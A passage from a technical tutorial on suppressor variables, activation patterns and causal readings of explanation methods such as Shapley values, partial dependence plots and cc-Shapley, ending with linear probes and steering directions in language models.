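Solving for severity gives the best prediction, 0.1·pressure − 0.05·age. The age term subtracts the normal rise in blood pressure with age. Without age as an input, the model would overestimate severity in older patients. If two patients have the same blood pressure and one is 20 years older, the model predicts a severity one unit lower for the older patient. A doctor who saw only the negative weight might wrongly conclude that age protects against the disease. The total effect of age on the prediction, including its effect through pressure, is −0.05 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.

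The zero effect depends on X2 being the disturbance itself. In the brain recordings, X2 is a second sensor, and the heartbeat affects both sensors. A stronger heartbeat still leaves the prediction unchanged, but tampering with the second sensor changes X2 without changing X1, so raising X2 by one unit this way lowers the prediction by one unit. The heartbeat is a parent of X2 that is missing from the inputs, so the agreement result no longer applies.

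### How large can the weight be?

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier separates two conditions that differ only in channel 1. The noise in the two channels is correlated at about −0.77, and the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

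That factor of two depends on the units, because channel 2 varies much less than channel 1. After standardisation, channel 2's weight is 0.43 times as large as channel 1's. In any model with one informative feature and one suppressor, the suppressor's standardised weight equals the informative feature's standardised weight times the correlation between the features, apart from the sign. The suppressor's weight therefore can't be larger than the informative feature's, and it is small if the features are weakly correlated.

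With more features, this limit disappears. Suppose two sensors each record Y plus the same disturbance D plus their own noise, a third records D alone, and all of these components have variance 1. The best weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which become 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67 when standardised. The suppressor therefore has the largest weight in absolute value, whether or not the weights are standardised.

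### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues describe a predictive model's weights as a filter. A good filter has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight can do both, so we can't tell from the weights which features contain the signal. This matters if, for example, a surgeon wants to know which brain tissue is involved in a function before cutting near it.

To find where the signal appears, they reverse the direction of the regression. Instead of combining the features to get the output, they ask how much each feature varies with the output. The answer is the activation pattern:

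a = Σw / Var(Ŷ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the column of weights. Each entry of Σw is the covariance of one feature with the output, so the entry for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ)

Each entry of the activation pattern is the coefficient from regressing that feature on the output alone. In the two-feature example, X1 has variance 2, X2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The entries of Σw are 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for X1 and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for X2. The output has variance 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in X1. The same formula gives the suppressor a zero in the classification example.

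If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, and the distinction between them doesn't matter. Brain recordings rarely come close to meeting these conditions, because neighbouring sensors pick up many of the same sources.

In a model fitted by least squares without a penalty, each feature has the same covariance with Ŷ as with Y. The activation pattern is therefore the same, up to a common scale factor, as the covariances we would get by comparing each feature with the target separately. A penalty breaks this equality. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the weights in the two-feature example become 0.84 and −0.76, which leaves some of the disturbance in the output and raises the suppressor's entry in the pattern to about 8% of X1's. Haufe and colleagues warn that the quality of a pattern depends on how well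 the model extracts the signal.

They tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They trained classifiers on 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each and correlated the resulting maps with the true signal pattern.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
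|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the target | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These values were stable across the data sets, so a significance test would not have removed them. A penalty that sets many weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because a suppressor may improve the model's predictions more than some of the informative channels do.

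Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but we can partly check an estimate because a single small source in the brain produces a predictable distribution of voltage over the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a five-minute recording of a person resting with closed eyes, then looked for the single source that best explained each rhythm's activation pattern and the one that best explained its weights. The voltages predicted from the best sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. The sources fitted to the patterns were also in regions known to produce such rhythms.

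### Which explanation methods give suppressors importance?

Many methods for explaining predictions assign each feature an importance score. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what popular methods compute for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. Applying several of their definitions to the regression of Y on X1 and X2 gives these scores:

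| Method | What it measures | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in Ŷ per unit of the feature, with the other fixed | 1 | −1 |
| Partial dependence | Slope of the average Ŷ when we set the feature and leave the other as it is | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Pixel flipping | Increase in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | 2 | 1 |
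| Marginal plot | Slope of the average Ŷ among cases with a given value of the feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with Ŷ, divided by the variance of Ŷ | 1 | 0 |

The methods that give X2 a score of zero use the correlation between the features. The others change or remove one feature while leaving the other unchanged. Shuffling X2, for example, pairs one case's disturbance with another case's X1, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it, and the error rises.

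Wilming and colleagues also found nonzero importance for the suppressor with LIME, which fits a linear model to a complex model's outputs near one input, and with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. The smallest change to the inputs that lowers Ŷ by 1 is to lower X1 by 0.5 and raise X2 by 0.5, although neither feature affects Y. The result for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, depends on the version. FIRM, a score based on how much the average prediction varies with a feature, gives the suppressor zero importance.

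Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on larger data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 64-pixel images with the same arrangement of signal and disturbance as in the earlier simulation. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each of 100 data sets, at several signal strengths, and counted a pixel as important if it contained any signal. They then measured how well each method's scores separated important from unimportant pixels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

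At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, activation patterns and FIRM scored close to 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to neural networks. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) and two methods that pass relevance backwards through a network scored in between. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, than to the lower left corner, which contained only signal. When the researchers removed the signal from the lower left corner, the classifiers had to rely more on the suppressor pixels and the explanations got worse.

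These results show that the problem isn't limited to a contrived pair of features. They are weaker evidence that activation patterns are the best explanations. The benchmark defines importance as association with the target, which is what the pattern measures in linear data, so we should expect the pattern to score best. Wilming and colleagues also note that the strength of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

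### Suppressors in non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights, so the formula for activation patterns doesn't apply directly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal, which explains one prediction at a time:

1. Fit a linear model that approximates the complex model near the chosen input, for example with LIME.
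2. Compute this linear model's output for the training data.
3. Regress each feature on that output, giving more weight to training cases near the chosen input.

The last step gives an activation pattern for one neighbourhood of the data. In practice, the method also adds a penalty to stabilise the estimates.

One example has two hidden signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is +1 if the two signals have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The best classifier uses the sign of the product (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Near any one input, the linear approximation has weights on x1, x2 and x3 proportional to s2, s1 and s1 − s2. The suppressor x3 therefore gets a nonzero weight unless the two signals are equal.

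Gjølbye and colleagues prove that PatternLocal gives x3 a score of exactly zero, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole data set. The result is exact only if the method gives distant cases nearly the same weight as close ones. The table shows each feature's score, relative to the largest, for an input with s1 = 2 and s2 = 1. It assumes that all three hidden variables are standard normal and that the weight on training cases follows a bell curve around the input.

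| Neighbourhood | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Very narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scores for a very narrow neighbourhood equal the original weights, so removing the suppressor requires a wider neighbourhood, which makes the scores less specific to the individual case.

The example also shows a problem with defining a feature's importance as its association with the target. Neither x1 nor x2 alone helps predict whether the two signals have the same sign. Each is as independent of the target as x3 is, so a rule that excludes x3 for being independent of the target would exclude all three features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in non-linear problems the useful information may lie only in the dependencies between features.

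The main test of PatternLocal used 64 × 64 images of simple block shapes on a noisy background. In the correlated version, the researchers smoothed the noise so that background pixels could help a classifier remove noise from the shapes. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. However, simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier, did as well or better on moving shapes with correlated noise. In the two-shape task, the other methods got worse as the share of correlated noise increased, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

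Another test of PatternLocal used 7,500 brain scan slices with artificial lesions. One measure was how far a method's importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the image's largest distance, so lower is better. When all regions were counted, PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than integrated gradients (0.101) and hardly better than LIME (0.171). When only regions with importance above 0.9 were counted, PatternLocal did best, at 0.102, compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the figure for integrated gradients varied greatly between images.

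These comparisons probably make PatternLocal look somewhat better than it is. The researchers tuned the methods' settings on images where they knew the correct answer, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several others had none. Users with real data can't tune the settings this way because they don't know the correct answer. PatternLocal also needs training cases similar to the one it explains, with images aligned in the same way, which is easier with brain scans than with ordinary photographs.

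### Is it a mistake to call a suppressor important?

Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations giving importance to suppressors mislead people in most of their intended uses. For example, a doctor may reject a sound model because the explanation highlights a feature the doctor knows is unrelated to the disease, and a scientist looking for new risk factors may investigate a feature that isn't one. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should, at minimum, give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property. Most popular methods fail it, and so does reading the weights of a linear model, even though many people consider linear models easy to interpret.

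It can also be unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Suppose an employer's test score equals an applicant's ability plus a gap between two groups that has nothing to do with ability. A model that predicts ability from the score and group membership will put a weight on group membership to subtract the gap. An auditor who sees that weight may suspect discrimination, but the predictions are independent of group. If the employer removes group membership from the inputs, the model will make different predictions for equally able applicants from different groups.

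In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) argue that it is useful for predictive models to include features unrelated to the outcome, and they blame misunderstandings on careless interpretation. A feature that is independent of the target but still improves the prediction must either affect another feature or share a cause with one. Researchers have used this reasoning, and assumed no hidden common causes, to infer that one brain rhythm influences another.

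The weight also correctly describes what the model computes. If the sensor for X2 fails and always reads zero, the mean squared error in the two-feature example rises from 0 to 1. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know this but would not learn it from the activation pattern. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging, but they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the data.

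Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, importance, for several quantities:

| | Weight | Effect on Ŷ | Effect on Y | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of −1 correctly describes how the prediction changes when someone edits that input to the model and leaves the others fixed. It misleads people who read it as evidence about Y. Critics argue convincingly that this happens often, because developers promote importance scores as a way for experts to compare a model's reasoning with their own knowledge of the subject. Reporting the activation pattern alongside the weight would help, since a large weight with a pattern near zero indicates a suppressor. To answer the question about discrimination, however, the auditor needs the causal effect on the prediction, which requires causal knowledge to determine.

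### What does the activation pattern miss?

An activation pattern measures association, so it has the usual weakness of associations as evidence of causes. Suppose we predict drownings from temperature and ice cream sales, where

- sales = temperature + error
- drownings = temperature + error

and temperature has variance 1. The best prediction is simply the temperature, so the weights are 1 for temperature and 0 for sales. The covariance of sales with the prediction is 1, the same as the variance of the prediction, so the activation pattern is (1, 1). Ice cream sales get as large an entry as temperature, although they affect neither drownings nor the prediction. In this case the weights are the better guide to causes.

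The activation pattern can also be close to zero for a strong cause. In the four-variable model with all three features as inputs, the pattern is about −0.05 for X1, 0.45 for X2 and −0.05 for X3. X1 and X3 each have an effect of −1 on Y, but their association with X2 almost cancels that effect in the pattern.

Haufe and colleagues recognise that a map of one brain process will also highlight other processes correlated with it, and that the data can't show why they are correlated. They don't regard this as a failure, because the highlighted channels are associated with the process under study.

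Whether the association has a causal meaning depends on the kind of experiment, and Weichwald and colleagues distinguish two. If the target is a stimulus that the experimenter assigns at random, neither brain activity nor a common cause can have influenced it, so any feature associated with the stimulus is an effect of it. The activation pattern then shows what the stimulus changes. If the target is a response, such as a movement that follows the brain activity, an associated feature may have caused the response or may only share a cause with it. For example, one region may drive both the movement and the activity of a second region. The second region then has a nonzero entry in the pattern, but stimulating it would not affect the movement.

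Comparing the pattern with the weights can also show which features a stimulus affects only indirectly. Suppose a random stimulus S affects X1, and X1 affects X2. Both features are associated with S, but X2 gets a weight of zero, like the more distant effects of the target in the previous section. So if the model includes the features in between, a feature with a nonzero pattern and zero weight is only an indirect effect of the stimulus.

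Weichwald and colleagues applied the same logic, using non-linear models, to brain recordings from 18 men who were shown instructions on a screen either to rest or to plan an arm movement. The instruction was associated with rhythms in many regions. Rhythms in some higher regions, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, did not help predict the instruction once the model included the other rhythms. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected these regions only through other brain activity.

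When the outcome is a response, a feature that has no association with it can't be a cause of it if faithfulness holds. In the earlier example, which violates faithfulness, X2 has a direct effect of 1.6 but a total effect of zero. Its activation pattern is zero, but its weight of 1.6 correctly gives its direct effect.

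## Do Shapley values and similar scores give causal influence?

Weights describe a whole model, but people often want to explain a single prediction, such as why a bank's model gave one applicant a low score. Shapley values do this by taking the difference between that prediction and the average prediction and dividing it among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The SHAP software package applies it to machine learning models.

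Suppose we know none of the applicant's features, so we expect the average prediction. We then reveal the features one at a time and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!)·Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers all n! orders of the n features, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the features in S. In every order, the changes add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the Shapley values do too.

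This definition doesn't specify how to compute v(S), which requires an assumption about the features outside S. Different assumptions give different scores, even for a linear model with two features.

### Two versions for a linear model

The simplest assumption is that the hidden features keep their usual distribution, whatever values we have revealed. This breaks the dependence between features. In a linear model, a hidden feature then contributes its weight times its mean, wᵢμᵢ. Revealing it changes this to wᵢxᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. The change is the same in every order, so

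φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, so it leaves out whatever the weight leaves out. In the second version of the four-variable model, X2 has a weight of zero, so its score is zero in every case, even though it has the largest effect on both Y and the prediction.

The conditional version instead uses what the revealed features tell us about the hidden ones. Take two jointly normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If we know only x₁, we expect X2 to be ρx₁, and if we know only x₂, we expect X1 to be ρx₂. With w₀ = 0, this gives

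- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = w₁x₁ + w₂ρx₁
- v({2}) = w₂x₂ + w₁ρx₂
- v({1, 2}) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

There are two orders, so the score of X1 is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1, 2}) − v({2}):

φ₁ = w₁x₁ + ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

If w₁ is zero, the model doesn't use X1, but X1's score is still ½ρw₂x₁ because knowing X1 changes what we expect X2 to be.

### Which version should we use?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that only the interventional version is right. Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a model that outputs the first one. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, while the interventional version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0.

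Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature in the world from the number typed into the model. Typing in a different number changes the output but not the other inputs, even if the features affect each other in the world. The hidden inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, and we don't need a causal graph of the features. Janzing and colleagues say that the paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version but used the interventional one as an easier approximation. They wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the software by making it match the definition.

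They also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. They defined a feature's true contribution as αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is its weight, and found that the interventional scores were closer to it. But that formula is the interventional score itself, so the experiments measure how far the conditional scores are from the interventional ones. The case for preferring interventional scores still rests on the argument about inputs.

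Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they recommend the interventional version for a bank explaining its own model. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version's scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting at the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The formula almost guarantees this, because setting an input to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly its interventional score. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, and it doesn't measure whether the changes would make them more likely to repay.

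Chen and colleagues recommend conditional Shapley values for research on a natural process. They took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by their average absolute scores. However many top-ranked genes they counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional scores assign some of the credit to the dropped genes. When Chen and colleagues used interventional scores for both the lasso and an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the elastic net found more of the true genes.

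The gene example is a favourable case for reading associations as causes, because every important gene was a cause of the response by design, no gene was an effect of it, and the researchers had measured all the causes. Spreading credit makes us less likely to miss a cause, but it doesn't distinguish a cause from a gene that is merely correlated with one.

Conditional scores can give credit to features that are not inputs to the model. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people. Body mass index got conditional credit although the model didn't include it. They suggest using such scores to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders excluded, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations could also do this.

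### Causal Shapley values

A third version accounts for causal relations among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines v(S) as the expected prediction after an intervention in the world sets the features in S to their values. Features that S affects then change accordingly, while features that only affect S, or share a cause with it, keep their usual distribution.

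We can compare the three versions on a chain in which X1 causes X2:

- X2 = 0.8·X1 + error
- Ŷ = 5·X1 + 10·X2

Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction when both features equal 1 is 15.

| | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(X1 only) | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| v(X2 only) | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| v(both) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
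| Score of X1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Score of X2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

If we observe that X2 is 1, we expect X1 to be 0.8, which adds 4 to the expected prediction. Setting X2 to 1 doesn't change X1, so the conditional and causal columns differ in the second row. If X2 caused X1 instead, with the same joint distribution, the interventional and conditional scores wouldn't change, but the causal scores would become 3 and 12.

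Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into a direct and an indirect part. In the chain, X1's score of 9 has a direct part of 5, from its own weight, and an indirect part of 4, from its effect on X2. X2's score is all direct. An interventional score has no indirect part, so it is zero for a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that affects the prediction only through other features.

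Even the causal score is not the total effect. Raising X1 by one unit raises the prediction by 5 + 10·0.8 = 13, but X1's score is 9, the average of 13 when we set X1 first and 5 when we set it last. The total effects of X1 and X2 are 13 and 10, which add up to 23, so scores that must add up to 15 can't both equal the total effects. An asymmetric version, which considers only orders that set causes before their effects, gives X1 the full 13 and X2 the remaining 2.

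To illustrate the difference on real data, Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that the season affects the weather. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13°C and with similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores attributed both predictions mainly to the temperature. The causal scores also reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The researchers find the causal explanation more natural, but leave it to future user studies to test whether practitioners agree.

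The interventional score therefore differs from the causal score in the same way that a feature's weight differs from its effect on the prediction, and neither score measures an effect on Y.

### Colliders and cc-Shapley

Causal Shapley values can also give a suppressor a nonzero score. In the earlier example with X1 = Y + X2 and Ŷ = X1 − X2, setting X2 first leaves the expected prediction unchanged, because X1 changes by the same amount. Setting X2 after X1 changes the prediction by −x₂. The causal score of X2 is the average of these two changes, −x₂/2, although X2 has no total effect on either the prediction or Y.

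Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the problem to colliders, using the example of patients who eat breakfast before a test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest, and is independent of what they ate. Carbohydrates are therefore a suppressor, like age in the earlier blood pressure example. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, so conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score.

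The proposed remedy treats the feature under study differently from the other features, which form its context. For each context S, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley) measures

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and averages the results over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. We observe the feature Xⱼ but set the context by intervention. If doctors set a patient's glucose level with a drip, that level would reveal nothing about diabetes, and neither would the patient's breakfast. Carbohydrates therefore get a score of zero. Glucose keeps a positive score, and knowing what the patient ate makes it more informative.

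Colliders can also reverse the sign of a real cause's score. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both body mass index and diabetes raise blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one.

They then generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target. For each model, they computed the coefficient on X1 with X1 alone, with X2 added as an ordinary regressor, and with X2 set by intervention. They estimated the causal graphs with DirectLiNGAM. In models where X2 acted mainly as a collider, adding it as a regressor usually moved the coefficient far from its value with X1 alone. Setting X2 by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged.

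This result follows from the theory, because intervening on a collider can't open a path. The test adds evidence that the method still works when an algorithm estimates the graph. However, the conditions were favourable, with 30,000 samples per model, non-normal errors and no hidden variables. The test also covered only a single context variable, not the full score, which is slow to calculate because the number of contexts doubles with each added feature.

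A cc-Shapley value is also not a causal effect on Y. Glucose gets a positive score although it doesn't cause diabetes in this example. The method removes associations that come from conditioning on colliders, but those that come from common causes can remain. In the earlier example of ice cream sales and drownings, suppose that the error in sales also has variance 1. Without context, each extra unit of sales predicts 0.5 more drownings. When temperature is set by intervention, extra sales predict no change in drownings. Averaging the two gives sales a score of 0.25 per unit, although they have no effect on drownings.

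### Relevant in one sense, irrelevant in another

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest first defining what it means for a feature to have no importance. A feature can be unimportant because the model's output never changes with it, because it is independent of the outcome, because the best predictor doesn't need it, or because intervening on it doesn't change the outcome. One of their examples is a chain X → M → Y, where X affects Y but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses M.

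We can apply these distinctions to features from earlier examples. The first column refers to the best linear model that uses all the features in the example.

| Feature | Gets a weight | Associated with Y | Improves the best prediction | Affects Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 in the second four-variable model | no | yes | no | yes |
| Suppressor X2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Z in the chain X → Y → Z | yes | yes | yes | no |
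| Ice cream sales, with temperature as an input | no | yes | no | no |

The first and last rows differ only in the last column, so we can't determine from the model or the associations which of these two features affects its outcome.

A score of zero also does not prove that a feature has no effect on the prediction, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues prove only the converse: a feature has a causal Shapley value of zero if intervening on it never changes the expected prediction, whatever other features we set. In the chain with X2 = 0.8·X1 + error, suppose we change the model to Ŷ = −4·X1 + 10·X2. Raising X1 by one unit raises the prediction by 8 − 4 = 4 if we set X1 first and lowers it by 4 if we set X1 last. These average to zero, so X1 has a causal Shapley value of zero in every case, although its total effect on the prediction is 4. Raskutti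 and colleagues know of no evidence on how often such cancellation happens in practice.

Their simulations show that how well a method does depends on the definition chosen. One dataset contained causal chains of three measured features, with only the last affecting the outcome directly. Sage, a Shapley method that scores features by how much they improve predictions, gave importance to the earlier features. It did worse than every other method when judged on which features a predictor can do without. But the earlier features affect the outcome indirectly, so someone looking for causes would want them included.

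### When does a partial dependence plot have a causal reading?

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as we vary one feature and leave the other inputs as they are in the data. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that if a model adds a function of one feature to a function of the others, the plot recovers the first function up to a constant. For a linear model, the plot is therefore a straight line whose slope is the feature's weight. The interventional Shapley value is the same line, shifted to average zero.

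Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that the partial dependence plot has the same formula as back-door adjustment, which averages over the other variables as in the first proof of the parents rule, except that the plot uses the model's prediction in place of the average of Y given X and those variables. The plot therefore shows the causal effect of X on Y if the model approximates this conditional average well and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. SLDS LMU's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* describes these two requirements as a good predictive model and domain knowledge, and adds a third, a visualisation tool.

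In the four-variable model with all three features as inputs, the plot shows the total effect of X1 but not of X2, because the other inputs are mediators for X2. We therefore have to check the criterion for each feature separately. High predictive accuracy isn't a sufficient check on the model either, since a ridge penalty can shrink an effect considerably with little loss of accuracy.

If the criterion fails, the plot still describes the model. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a feature's direct effect on the prediction, with the other inputs kept at their original values. It also defines a total dependence plot, which lets the other features respond to the intervention and so requires a causal model. For X2, that plot would have a slope of 0.4 instead of 2.

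A flat plot doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two independent features, where the second has mean zero. The plot for the first feature is flat because its positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

### A simulated company

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show what can happen when a company uses SHAP to choose a policy. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained boosted decision trees to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP values with the true effects.

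| Feature | Association in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | positive | none | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | negative | small, positive | Salespeople give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | positive | none | It reflects usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
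| Sales calls | positive, too small | positive | Part of the effect goes through other interactions, which are also an input |
| Economy | positive, about right | positive | It is unrelated to the other features and to the hidden variables |

Discounts, advertising and reported bugs had the three largest average SHAP values, and a manager would be wrong to read any of the three as a causal effect. The positive association with bug reports helps forecast revenue, but adding bugs would lose customers.

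The errors need different remedies. For advertising, the company has data on the confounders, so Dillon and colleagues could adjust for them with double machine learning, one of the "orthogonal" methods described earlier. They correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For sales calls, removing the other interactions from the model brought the SHAP values closer to the true effect. For discounts, double machine learning still gave a large negative estimate, because nobody had measured how much customers needed the product. To estimate that effect, the company would need an experiment or some other source of random variation in discounts.

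Dillon and colleagues add that when we don't know whether to control for a feature, controlling for it is generally safer, because leaving out a confounder can create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist, whereas an unnecessary control tends to hide or divide a real one. Their reasoning holds for mediators but not for colliders, such as glucose in the breakfast example.

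## Do the same limits apply to linear probes and feature graphs in language models?

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment and updates the list layer by layer. The list at one position and layer is a hidden state, h. Researchers use linear probes to test whether a hidden state contains information about some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts the property from h. To train one, researchers collect hidden states for labelled examples and fit weights w so that the score wᵀh is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

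A probe is therefore a predictive model with activations as its features. In a causal graph, arrows run from the activations to the probe's score, but none leave the score, because the language model never uses it. We can use the weights to read the property from the activations, but we can't infer from them how the model's output would change if we moved the activations along w.

Steering tests this directly by replacing h with h + α·v, where v is a chosen direction and α the strength, and letting the model continue from there. For a small α, an output such as the log odds of a word changes by about α·gᵀv, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to h. Training a probe doesn't use g, so the probe's weights w may point in quite a different direction. *Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2023 paper on steering models towards truthful answers, describes two natural choices for v: w itself,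 or the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

### Probe weights and mean differences

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden states with and without the property, and let Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose both classes are normal with the same covariance matrix Σ. The log density of each class is then −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) plus a constant. If we subtract one from the other, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, which leaves

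log odds of the property = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)ᵀh + constant

The best probe therefore has weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the inverse covariance times the mean difference.

Least squares gives the same direction without assuming normality. Let y be 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest, and let c be the variance of y. The covariance of h with y is c·Δμ. The covariance of h over both classes together is Σ + c·ΔμΔμᵀ, because the class averages differ too. The least-squares weights satisfy

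(Σ + c·ΔμΔμᵀ)w = c·Δμ

Rearranging gives Σw = c·(1 − Δμᵀw)·Δμ. The right-hand side is a number times Δμ, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. If we instead regress each activation on y, the coefficients are the mean difference Δμ, which is the probe's activation pattern up to scale.

For example, take two activations:

- h₁ = 2·y + d + e
- h₂ = d

Here d is another property of the text, such as its formality, and e is noise. Both have variance 1 and are independent of y. The mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class, h₁ has variance 2, h₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2, −2). The probe's negative weight on h₂ subtracts d from h₁, which makes h₂ a suppressor.

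The table compares the two directions, scaled to length 1. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The last three columns give the effect on the output of a unit step along each direction, for three ways later layers might use the activations.

| Direction | AUROC | Output = h₁ | Output = h₁ − h₂ | Output = h₁ + h₂ |
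|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe (0.71, −0.71) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |

The probe is always better at detection, but it can be better or worse at steering, or have no effect. The hidden states and labels are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in. A step along the probe also lowers h₂, which could make the text less formal if the model uses h₂ to control formality.

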